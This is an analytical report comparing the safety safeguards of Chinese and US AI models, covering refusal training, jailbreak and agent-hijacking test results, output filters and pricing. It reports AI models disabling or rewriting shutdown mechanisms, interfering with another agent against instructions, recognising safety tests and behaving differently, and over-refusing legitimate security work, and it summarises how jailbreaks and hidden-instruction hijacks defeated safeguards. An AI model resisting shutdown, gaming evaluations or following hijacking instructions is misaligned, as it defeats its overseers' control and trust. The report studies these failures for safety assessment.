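In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested V4.1 Flash-1017, an update of DeepSeek's smaller model. The 34 evaluations measured whether an AI agent goes beyond its instructions, evades human oversight or improperly influences people when nobody is trying to misuse it. A model could do well on all of them and still help a criminal who asks, so they cannot show whether DeepSeek fixed the weakness that FAR.AI found.

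According to Reuters, the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In a long-running task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been instructed not to interfere.

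The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that careful instructions can prevent much of this behaviour, but customers have to know to add them. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it may behave differently in normal use. The group received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek and ran the tests through the public API.

The improvement coincided with a mixed change in price. Vals AI (2026) found that the September version of V4.1 Flash had list prices two to four times those of its predecessor, but cost less per test on most agent benchmarks because it used far fewer tokens. A change in safeguards could therefore be matched to either the higher token price or the generally lower cost per task, and one model's history is not enough to separate the two.

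### The August version of V4 Pro

Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, provided a more direct test of the trend in November 2026. DeepSeek paid it to compare the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with three models from other companies. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), 16 of the 36 evaluations measured capabilities, 13 behaviour and seven resistance to attack.

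Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one, but jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails around the model raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If Concordia measured the 65-point fall without guardrails, adding them recovered at most about 47 of those points. The model rewrote scripts to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant tests without guardrails and 12% with them. Like Fangcun, Concordia warned that the model often recognised shutdown tests.

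People who download the weights do not benefit from the API's guardrails. Concordia found that the model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than through an API that had them. With guardrails on, it did at least as well as comparable open-weight models. This is evidence that DeepSeek's models can be reasonably well protected on a service that invests in filters, and it fits the pattern in DeepSeek's own R1 results.

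DeepSeek was willing to pay for a test it could not veto, which suggests that it now takes safety more seriously, or at least wants customers and regulators to think so. Other Chinese companies are doing the same. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent worked with two safety firms, including Fangcun, to test its Hy4 model before release.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek also published a 12-page risk policy. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model that DeepSeek approves for its own service will need separate approval before the company publishes its weights. 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that for every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek will run tests without the service's guardrails. These tests address the gap in safeguards between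 the hosted model and the bare weights.

The policy may still allow releases with weak safeguards. It sorts models into three levels by comparing their dangerous capabilities with those of rival models. Models below the strongest open-weight model go into the lowest level, where DeepSeek can release them after ordinary safety tests. Only the two higher levels require an ethics committee to approve the release of weights. Concordia found that the August V4 Pro was below the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested, so that model would probably fall into the lowest level despite its poor resistance to jailbreaks. The threshold also rises when another company publishes a more dangerous model, which lets DeepSeek release a more capable one without committee approval.

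### Why a known jailbreak still worked

Between R1 and late 2026, DeepSeek's models got better at refusing plain requests and at behaving as agents, and the company allowed more outside scrutiny. Their resistance to jailbreaks improved much less, especially in the bare weights. The old V3.2 jailbreak is a clue to why, because DeepSeek had the chance to fix it.

FAR.AI presented the failure as a problem with open release, since nobody can patch copies that people have already downloaded. That applies to V3.2, but V4 Pro was a new set of weights with the same weakness, and DeepSeek could have trained it to resist the public jailbreak before releasing it. The company could also have blocked the prompt on its own API, where FAR.AI ran the attack.

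A lack of money does not convincingly explain this failure either. Trying a public jailbreak on a new model takes minutes, and training against one known prompt costs very little compared with building V4 Pro. Employing people to look for new jailbreaks all year is more expensive, and DeepSeek may have had too few of them. It should be able to afford them now. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) reports a $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, although this does not show what the company could spend on safety in the spring.

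Low priority is the explanation that best fits the evidence. DeepSeek had published its own figure of 85.9% for R1 months earlier, so it knew that jailbreaks were a problem, and a basic check of known prompts would have caught this one. Still, blocking it would have achieved little, because FAR.AI's next attack took only about 45 minutes. A safety team might sensibly skip a patch that delays attackers by half an hour and work on a more general defence, but there is no sign in V4 Pro's results that DeepSeek had found one by April.

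Price competition could explain why DeepSeek gave safeguards low priority, since weak safeguards did not drive customers away. Fangcun said V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release, at about 33.6 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek's record is a poor test of whether falling prices weaken safeguards. Its models became cheaper relative to US ones between 2025 and 2026, but their jailbreak resistance could hardly have got worse, because R1's had already failed almost completely. Agent behaviour and refusals of harmful requests made without a jailbreak could have got worse, but both seem to have improved.

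## Kimi and GLM: the safeguards of two other low-cost developers

If DeepSeek is unusually careless, its failures are poor evidence about cheap models in general. Two other Chinese developers, both based in Beijing, allow a comparison. Z.ai, which Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Like DeepSeek, both compete with US companies on price and publish their models' weights. If low prices and open release were enough to make safeguards weak, GLM and Kimi should fail the same tests as DeepSeek.

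### What the models cost

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests how well models can hack and compares the cost of each Chinese model with that of a Claude model of similar ability. The first cost column below covers one simulated attack on a company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The second covers tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt.

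| Model | One simulated attack | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The simulated attacks averaged $0.85 per million tokens for the Claude models and $0.46 for GLM-5.2, counting both input and output. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put GLM-5.2's running cost at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, which cites Artificial Analysis, puts it at as little as a quarter.

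GLM-5.2 is cheap compared with Claude, but each run cost almost 39 times as much as a run on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Unless Z.ai's computing costs are also far higher, it has more money per token than DeepSeek to spend on safeguards. Kimi is harder to compare on cost because the UK and US governments' assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't report costs.

### GLM-5.2 and malicious requests

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Misuse of GLM-5.2 could therefore do more harm than misuse of the DeepSeek models that CAISI tested in 2025.

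GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, both without a jailbreak and under the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks in CAISI's set. An attacker who picked one of these jailbreaks at random would usually have less success. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of requests in the 2025 evaluation. The two tests used different requests, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

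The 2026 assessment allows a fairer comparison, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on its own servers with no added filters. It found GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks than the other two. The caution is reasonable, because with 30 requests, one extra answer raises the compliance rate by 3.3 percentage points. Still, all three models ran under the same conditions, so neither open release nor a missing filter can explain the difference between them.

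GLM-5.2 did worse on CAISI's private set of sensitive biology questions. It answered a much larger share of them than the US models did, with and without a jailbreak, and its answers contained more of the relevant detail. The other Chinese models answered even more.

The biology gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models is hard to interpret because the US models had their developers' classifiers on, and these provide much of the protection in biology. The gap therefore reflects both weaker refusal training at Z.ai and the absence of a filter. It may also reflect a different view of what a model should refuse, since students and vaccine researchers can ask sensitive biology questions.

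### Hijacking GLM-5.2's agents

CAISI tested agent hijacking with four harmful tasks and three ways of delivering the malicious instructions (email, calendar entry or document), for twelve combinations. For each combination, it picked whichever of 31 public attacks did best on one group of scenarios, then measured that attack on a different group. Using a different group keeps a lucky first result from making an attack look stronger than it is. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

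These attacks were already online, so Z.ai could have trained its model against them. CAISI also used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model, and repeated the search five times on one task and one route. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US models, which again benefited from their filters.

GLM-5.2's result shows that a Chinese developer charging about half as much as Anthropic can build agents that resist known hijacking attacks. Low prices and open weights therefore did not make DeepSeek's poor hijacking result in 2025 inevitable.

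### Help with writing exploits

GLM-5.2's safeguards mostly disappeared when a hacking task had no openly malicious purpose. CAISI gave the models ten tasks from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that uses recent flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to make a program do something its makers did not intend. CAISI counted how many steps each model completed, up to 300, before the model refused or a filter blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

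Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time. But other testers got similar results. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. AISI also reported that safeguards barely impeded its tests of open-weight models. The only refusals it described came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task until testers retried it. GLM-5.2's advantage over DeepSeek therefore does not seem to extend to practical hacking work.

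The likely reason for the difference between these results and GLM-5.2's refusal of most malicious requests is that the model reacts more to a request's stated purpose than to the work involved. This stops people who say they want to commit a crime, but few criminals have any reason to say so.

Refusing more hacking work would also hurt defenders. Security teams write exploits to find out how dangerous a flaw is, and they study attacks to stop them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach it had suffered involving OpenAI's models, after the guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

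US companies can reduce this problem with identity checks. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai cannot check who uses a model it releases openly, so it has to choose one level of refusal for both defenders and attackers. Open release is therefore a better explanation than price for why GLM-5.2 will write exploits.

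Commercial pressure may push in the same direction, because a model that helps with security work can attract customers whose requests US models have refused. If so, Z.ai may benefit much more from the extra sales that weak safeguards bring than from the money it saves by not building stronger ones.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive hacking operations. The institutes gave no refusal rate, so K3's safeguards cannot be ranked against GLM-5.2's from this assessment.

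Most of the assessment measured ability. The table below combines its results with the exact benchmark scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

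The institutes turned off the US models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the table compares the models' abilities, not their safeguards. Members of the public trying the same tasks would have run into filters on the US models, but with K3 they would have had roughly the abilities shown in the table.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a path for the attacker to follow, so a well-run company's network would be harder to attack. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A person with a downloaded copy could repeat the attempt as often as they could afford.

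K3's lower ability limits the harm its weak safeguards can allow, as it did for DeepSeek V3.1 in 2025. But K3 overtook GLM-5.2 only a month after GLM-5.2 came out. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

The institutes published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026). Four days was too short to retrain and retest a model of K3's size, so Moonshot would have had to delay the release to act on the assessment.

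### Kimi K3.1 Pro: fewer skills, same weakness

Moonshot took a different approach with K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October. It said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability and planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This safeguard has an advantage over refusal training because a jailbreak cannot make a model use a skill it lacks. A user might restore some of the ability with further training, but this takes more work than copying a prompt. The claim rests on Moonshot's own statement and covers only hacking.

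FAR.AI, which had earlier broken DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards, published a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards on 9 November. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they attacked it using the same short piece of text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The text worked in every area they tested.

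K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore have almost the same profile. Both refuse nearly every undisguised request, but their safeguards fail almost completely against an attack that takes little skill to reuse. The 99.4% is the highest rate the researchers reported, so some of their results were probably lower. The figure also does not show how useful the model's hacking help was after Moonshot's changes. The announced cut offers no such protection in biology and chemistry.

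Moonshot's refusal training had looked better than DeepSeek's in earlier comparisons. The AI safety company Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 resisted an old public jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, found Kimi effectively tied with Claude on standard safety benchmarks, with DeepSeek V4 Pro behind. Both sources are weak, but they agree. Their findings are also compatible with the K3.1 Pro result, because a model trained to resist well-known jailbreaks can still be vulnerable to a new one.

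Agarwal's audit shows how misleading a fixed set of old jailbreaks can be. On a test where lower scores mean more resistance, Kimi K3 scored 0.048, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.032 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.203. By this measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was safer than Claude, although low-skill attackers in the *Security Stress Test* had succeeded against the DeepSeek model at least 98% of the time. GLM-5.2's good jailbreak result may be misleading for the same reason, because it also came from public prompts. CAISI's search for new hijacking attacks suggests that GLM-5.2 would resist longer than its open-weight rivals but would also fail eventually.

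Some models may also behave better because they notice they are being tested. Neo Research put models into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they recognised the test and adjusted their answers. The rate was 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The models with better safety records therefore also recognised the test more often. Test recognition matters less for refusals of blunt requests, because a criminal's blunt request looks much like a tester's, so a model that refuses one should refuse the other.

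### Bare weights and the companies' own services

CAISI ran the bare weights of GLM-5.2 in the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve. The model should therefore have behaved as it does on Z.ai's service, apart from any filter Z.ai adds. CAISI did not test the service itself, so its results don't measure how well Z.ai's safeguards work there.

There is some evidence about Moonshot's safeguards. Agarwal, working alone, tested Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's service and on Together, a third-party host that ran the published weights without a filter. The table shows the share of prompts that got no answer.

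| Where K3 ran | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Together, no filter | 86.5% | 4% |
| Moonshot, filter on | 98% | 70% |

Moonshot's filter stopped most of the unsafe prompts that the model would have answered, but it also blocked 70% of the harmless ones. Tests like this often use harmless prompts written to resemble dangerous ones, so ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals. K3 ran with its reasoning mode on at Moonshot and off at Together, which may have affected the results. But many of the blocked prompts got an empty reply, which suggests that a filter blocked them rather than the model refusing.

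If the figures are roughly right, Moonshot was willing to annoy customers on its paid service for safety or legal compliance. This suggests that price competition had not yet forced it to drop its filters. However, the filtering also gives users a reason to move to a host without it. K3 users who did so lost the filter, but the model itself still refused most plainly unsafe prompts.

CAISI tested only what a person can get out of a model by prompting it. It described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals. GLM-5.2's better refusals therefore help mainly against people who use an unmodified copy, either at home or through a host. These people probably include most casual misusers, but not a well-organised group with technical staff.

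### Why the three companies differ

The developers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 are subject to the same Chinese rules, so regulation cannot explain why GLM-5.2 resists public jailbreaks better, though it may explain what the companies have in common. Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The Chinese-language rate was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528. The companies' models seem to behave similarly on the topics their government cares about most, but differ in how well they resist jailbreaks and hijacking.

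Lack of money does not explain the difference well either. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI, so the refusal training in GLM-5.2 cannot have needed the budget of a large US company. This strengthens the case that DeepSeek could have blocked the public jailbreak that still worked on V4 Pro. Z.ai may have had more reason than DeepSeek to spend money on safeguards. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, and a misuse scandal could cost its shareholders a lot.

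Price is harder to rule out as an explanation. GLM-5.2 cost far more to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro and had better safeguards, as we would expect if thin margins lead developers to cut safety work. But this compares only two models, and their developers also differ in ownership, customers and priorities. Despite its higher price, GLM-5.2 still helped with every exploit task.

Moonshot and Z.ai both later made sacrifices to reduce the risk from hacking. Moonshot cut K3.1 Pro's abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were released. These measures suggest that the companies cared about more than undercutting their rivals, but fear of regulation might also explain them,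 since Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Both measures dealt with hacking, the risk that government testers had just publicised, and neither would have made the models less willing to answer questions about biology.

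## Cheap and flagship models from the same company

Comparing a company's budget model with its own flagship avoids the differences in ownership, customers and priorities that complicate comparisons between DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. These cards show budget models refusing harmful requests about as often as flagships do. The main difference is in the filters around the model, which both companies say they set according to how dangerous the model's abilities are. However, a company's more capable models also cost more, so comparing its models at one time cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of price. Budget models that became both cheaper and more capable provide a better test.

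### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 had lighter protection

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, in October 2025 under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Its larger models at the time, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, were under the stricter ASL-3. Each level is a set of safety and security measures, and Anthropic's policy requires stricter levels for more capable models. Haiku 4.5 received the lower level because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, it posed only limited risks of helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

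Anthropic based its decision to release Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 on tests designed to rule out the need for ASL-3. The model's *System Card* (2025) reports that it stayed well below the ASL-3 thresholds. It performed about as well as the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had also released under ASL-2.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard adds filters that work while the model is answering. The company also pays people who report universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets for new ones. Its tests indicated that the real-time defences substantially increase the time and skill an attacker needs.

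Haiku 4.5's own refusals were at least as good as those of the larger models. It responded safely to 99.38% of harmful requests, compared with 99.29% for Sonnet 4.5 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1. Haiku 4.5, the cheapest of the three, did slightly better than Opus 4.1, the most expensive, and their margins of error do not overlap.

Haiku 4.5's few failures were mostly in the area that ASL-3 is meant to cover. Anthropic found that the model occasionally answered harmful questions about biological and radiological weapons with high-level information, apparently because it treated the questions as academic. In one case it outlined in general terms how to make a dangerous virus, which its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, had refused to do. Anthropic judged that the answer was not detailed enough to be harmful. This supports the decision to use ASL-2, because a model can do little damage by failing to refuse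 if it has little dangerous information to give.

Haiku 4.5 was also worse at telling harmful hacking requests from legitimate ones. When Anthropic added instructions telling its coding agents to be careful, Haiku 4.5 refused 99% of malicious requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 96%. But Haiku 4.5 helped with only 88% of legitimate security requests, while Sonnet 4.5 helped with all of them. A small model can therefore match a larger one's refusal rate on malicious requests while turning away more legitimate users.

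### The rule that safeguards follow capability

OpenAI uses a similar rule. Its Preparedness Framework rates models on their ability to cause severe harm, and a High rating requires safeguards that reduce the risk enough. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. In hacking, a model is High if it could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI says it matches the safeguards on each GPT-5.6 model to what that model can do.

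Suppose, for illustration, that a flagship could give useful help with 40 of 100 dangerous requests, and a filter stops 95% of that help, so two dangerous answers get through. A small model that could help with only two of the 100 requests would give just as many without a filter. If the filter also mistakenly blocks one in every thousand honest requests, it annoys customers of both models equally, but it prevents 38 dangerous answers from the flagship and at most two from the small model.

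The rule can also give a cheaper model stronger safeguards than its own ability requires. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, the company said that the model was much weaker at hacking than its best model, Mythos 5, and so had safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Both were more capable than Sonnet 5. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and hacking tasks.

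One weakness of the rule is that it is based on what a model can do, not on how much of it an attacker can afford to use. Someone who sends scam messages or tries simple attacks on thousands of poorly defended websites needs a cheap model more than a highly capable one. OpenAI recognises part of this problem, as its plans for hacking misuse cover small groups with few resources who attack many weak targets at once. For this kind of misuse, a budget model may be as dangerous as a flagship, and its refusals matter just as much.

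### Three sizes of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three High in biology and hacking. OpenAI had never before given a High rating to a smaller model in a family, so GPT-5 mini, which matched DeepSeek's best model in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, did not have one.

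The smaller models' abilities explain the change. All three outscored a strong human expert on a virology troubleshooting test. On another biology test, Terra did better than Sol, scoring 84.1% against an expert baseline of 80% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

The three models share most of their safeguards. OpenAI trained them all to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biology and hacking topics and sends anything suspicious to a second model that can block the answer. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly cross its limits, and it reserves the most sensitive abilities for customers it has vetted.

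OpenAI added one safeguard to Sol and Terra that Luna lacks. Classifiers monitor patterns inside the model as it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it.

OpenAI says it tailored the safeguards to each model's abilities, which would explain why Luna lacks this layer. Another possible reason is cost, since the company has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model and may not have thought that worthwhile for its cheapest one. The cost per request is a less likely reason, because the classifiers read signals that the model produces anyway. The card does not give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

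It is also unclear how much protection Luna loses. OpenAI found that its monitoring caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples. These figures are for the whole system, with no separate figure for Luna.

Even the flagship's extra layer did not make it secure. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. The institute had access to the safeguards' inner workings, which real attackers would lack, and OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak the institute reported. But the institute expected to find more, so Luna may be only a little easier than Sol for a skilled attacker to misuse.

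When Sol blocks a request, OpenAI also lets the customer retry it on a less capable model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. This makes false alarms less annoying, and it makes sense as long as the weaker model is much less able to give dangerous help. As small models improve, the option becomes riskier unless their safeguards improve too.

### The scores side by side

The table compares models of different sizes from the same generation on the same tests. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model behaved safely. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row. The companies ran the tests without the filters they add when serving the models to customers. Budget model prices are in dollars per million input and output tokens.

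| Test | Budget model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 ($1 / $5) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
| Harmful requests | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Haiku 5.5 ($0.10 / $0.50) | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
| Harmful coding requests | 84.3 | 85.2 | 81.0 |
| Harmful tasks on a computer | 82.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna (about $0.20 / $1.00) | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
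| Violent crime | 94.0 | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| Most dangerous biology requests | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.3 |
| Hacking requests from real use | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Hijacking through search and other tools | 89.7 | 94.6 | 91.0 |

The 2026 Anthropic scores come from Anthropic's model summaries (2026). The Haiku prices come from Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). The Luna price is an estimate based on Willison's remark that GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, cost half as much as its GPT-5.6 equivalent.

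The budget model did at least as well as the largest one in every row except hijacking. Most of the gaps are small. For example, the difference between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on harmful coding requests is two of the 61 requests in the test. These results suggest that companies don't skimp on refusal training for their cheap models. That makes sense, because a company can reuse much of the work it put into the flagship's training examples and methods on smaller models.

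OpenAI also tested kinds of content that the table doesn't show, and Luna was clearly worse than Sol in one of them, gore. Luna handled 58.5% of difficult gore requests safely, compared with 70.8% for Sol. But Sol was the weakest of the three models in long conversations about self-harm, where 85.6% of its replies followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 90.5% for Luna.

Small models lag most consistently in resisting agent hijacking. In a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks by the security company Gray Swan and British and American government testers, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% of the time against Opus 5.5. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 6% against Opus 5.5. Anthropic presents Haiku 5.5 as a good choice for using web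 browsers, where hidden instructions are a particular danger. Attackers' success rate against it was 24.4% on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, but only 0.2% on coding.

Resisting hijacking probably depends more on general ability than refusing harmful requests does. The model has to keep track of who gave which instruction during a long task, and smaller models are worse at this. OpenAI found a similar pattern with accidents. When a coding task put a user's own changes at risk, Sol avoided overwriting them 83% of the time and Luna 73%. Spending more on safety training might narrow these gaps, but a company could not close them as easily as it could improve refusals by adding training examples.

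The flagship's refusals can also get worse while its overall protection gets stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious ones least often. Anthropic gave it a broader set of external biology filters than it uses on its smaller models, and set its hacking filters to block more than strictly necessary until it could reduce their false alarms. A company with good filters can let the model itself be more permissive, so the table probably understates how well protected the flagships are when customers use them.

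### Budget models that catch up with older flagships

A budget model released today may be more capable than a flagship from a year or two ago. If companies reserved safeguards for expensive models, attackers could get the old flagship's abilities at a low price and without its safeguards. The capability rule should prevent this if companies apply it promptly to small models.

The period before GPT-5.6 gives some reason for concern. OpenAI had treated the main reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology since its release in August 2025, but it gave no smaller model a High rating until July 2026. In between, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, and it considered GPT-5.4 mini close enough to V4 Pro in performance to compare their costs. GPT-5.4 mini, a budget model, was therefore probably near GPT-5 in general capability but had no High rating.

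This is weak evidence of a gap in protection. CAISI measured performance on a broad set of tasks, and a small model can match a larger one at coding while scoring much lower on biology knowledge. OpenAI may also have run some of the same filters on GPT-5.4 mini without being required to.

The rule worked better for the GPT-5.6 models. *GPT-5.6*, thezvi's blog review of the system card, quotes OpenAI describing Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost. Terra, like GPT-5.5, was rated High for hacking, and it also got the new classifiers that monitor the model as it writes. Luna got an updated version of GPT-5.5's classifiers. A customer who switched from GPT-5.5 to one of these cheaper models would not have lost a layer of filtering. OpenAI kept the same safeguards when it updated Sol and Luna in August.

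Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, is the best test of whether price pressure weakens safeguards. Its token price was a tenth of Haiku 4.5's and the same as GPT-6 Luna's, OpenAI's rival small model. This looks like price competition, although Anthropic's costs may also have fallen. Willison points out that the real price cut was smaller, because the same text uses about 1.25 times as many tokens with the new model, and the token price is five times as high beyond 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) puts the average saving at about 75%.

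Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 stronger safeguards than Haiku 4.5, the opposite of what would be expected if lower prices had led the company to cut back on them. It judged that Haiku 5.5 could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1. Haiku 4.5 had stayed below the comparable ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic therefore gave Haiku 5.5 the same automated filters for chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, a larger model that did better on the relevant tests.

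The model's own behaviour also improved. The table below shows results from tests that Anthropic ran on both versions.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful coding requests | 66.6% | 84.3% |
| Helped with legitimate security requests | 88.7% | 98.9% |
| Refused harmful tasks on a computer | 58.9% | 82.6% |
| Hijacked within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% |

Haiku 5.5 refused more of the harmful coding requests and helped with more of the legitimate ones, so it did not improve by refusing everything that looked suspicious. In another test, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models hijacked Haiku 4.5 in 58% of attempts on coding tasks and Haiku 5.5 in less than 0.1%. The attacker had not trained against Haiku 5.5, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement.

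Anthropic's decision shows that a company can sharply cut the price of a small model and strengthen its protections at the same time. But one case does not show that price competition never weakens safeguards. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, and might have added more protection if it had not been trying to match OpenAI's price.

Haiku 5.5's safeguards against hacking are more open to doubt. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the model is also better at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's summary of the model describes its biology safeguards in detail but does not mention any filters for hacking.

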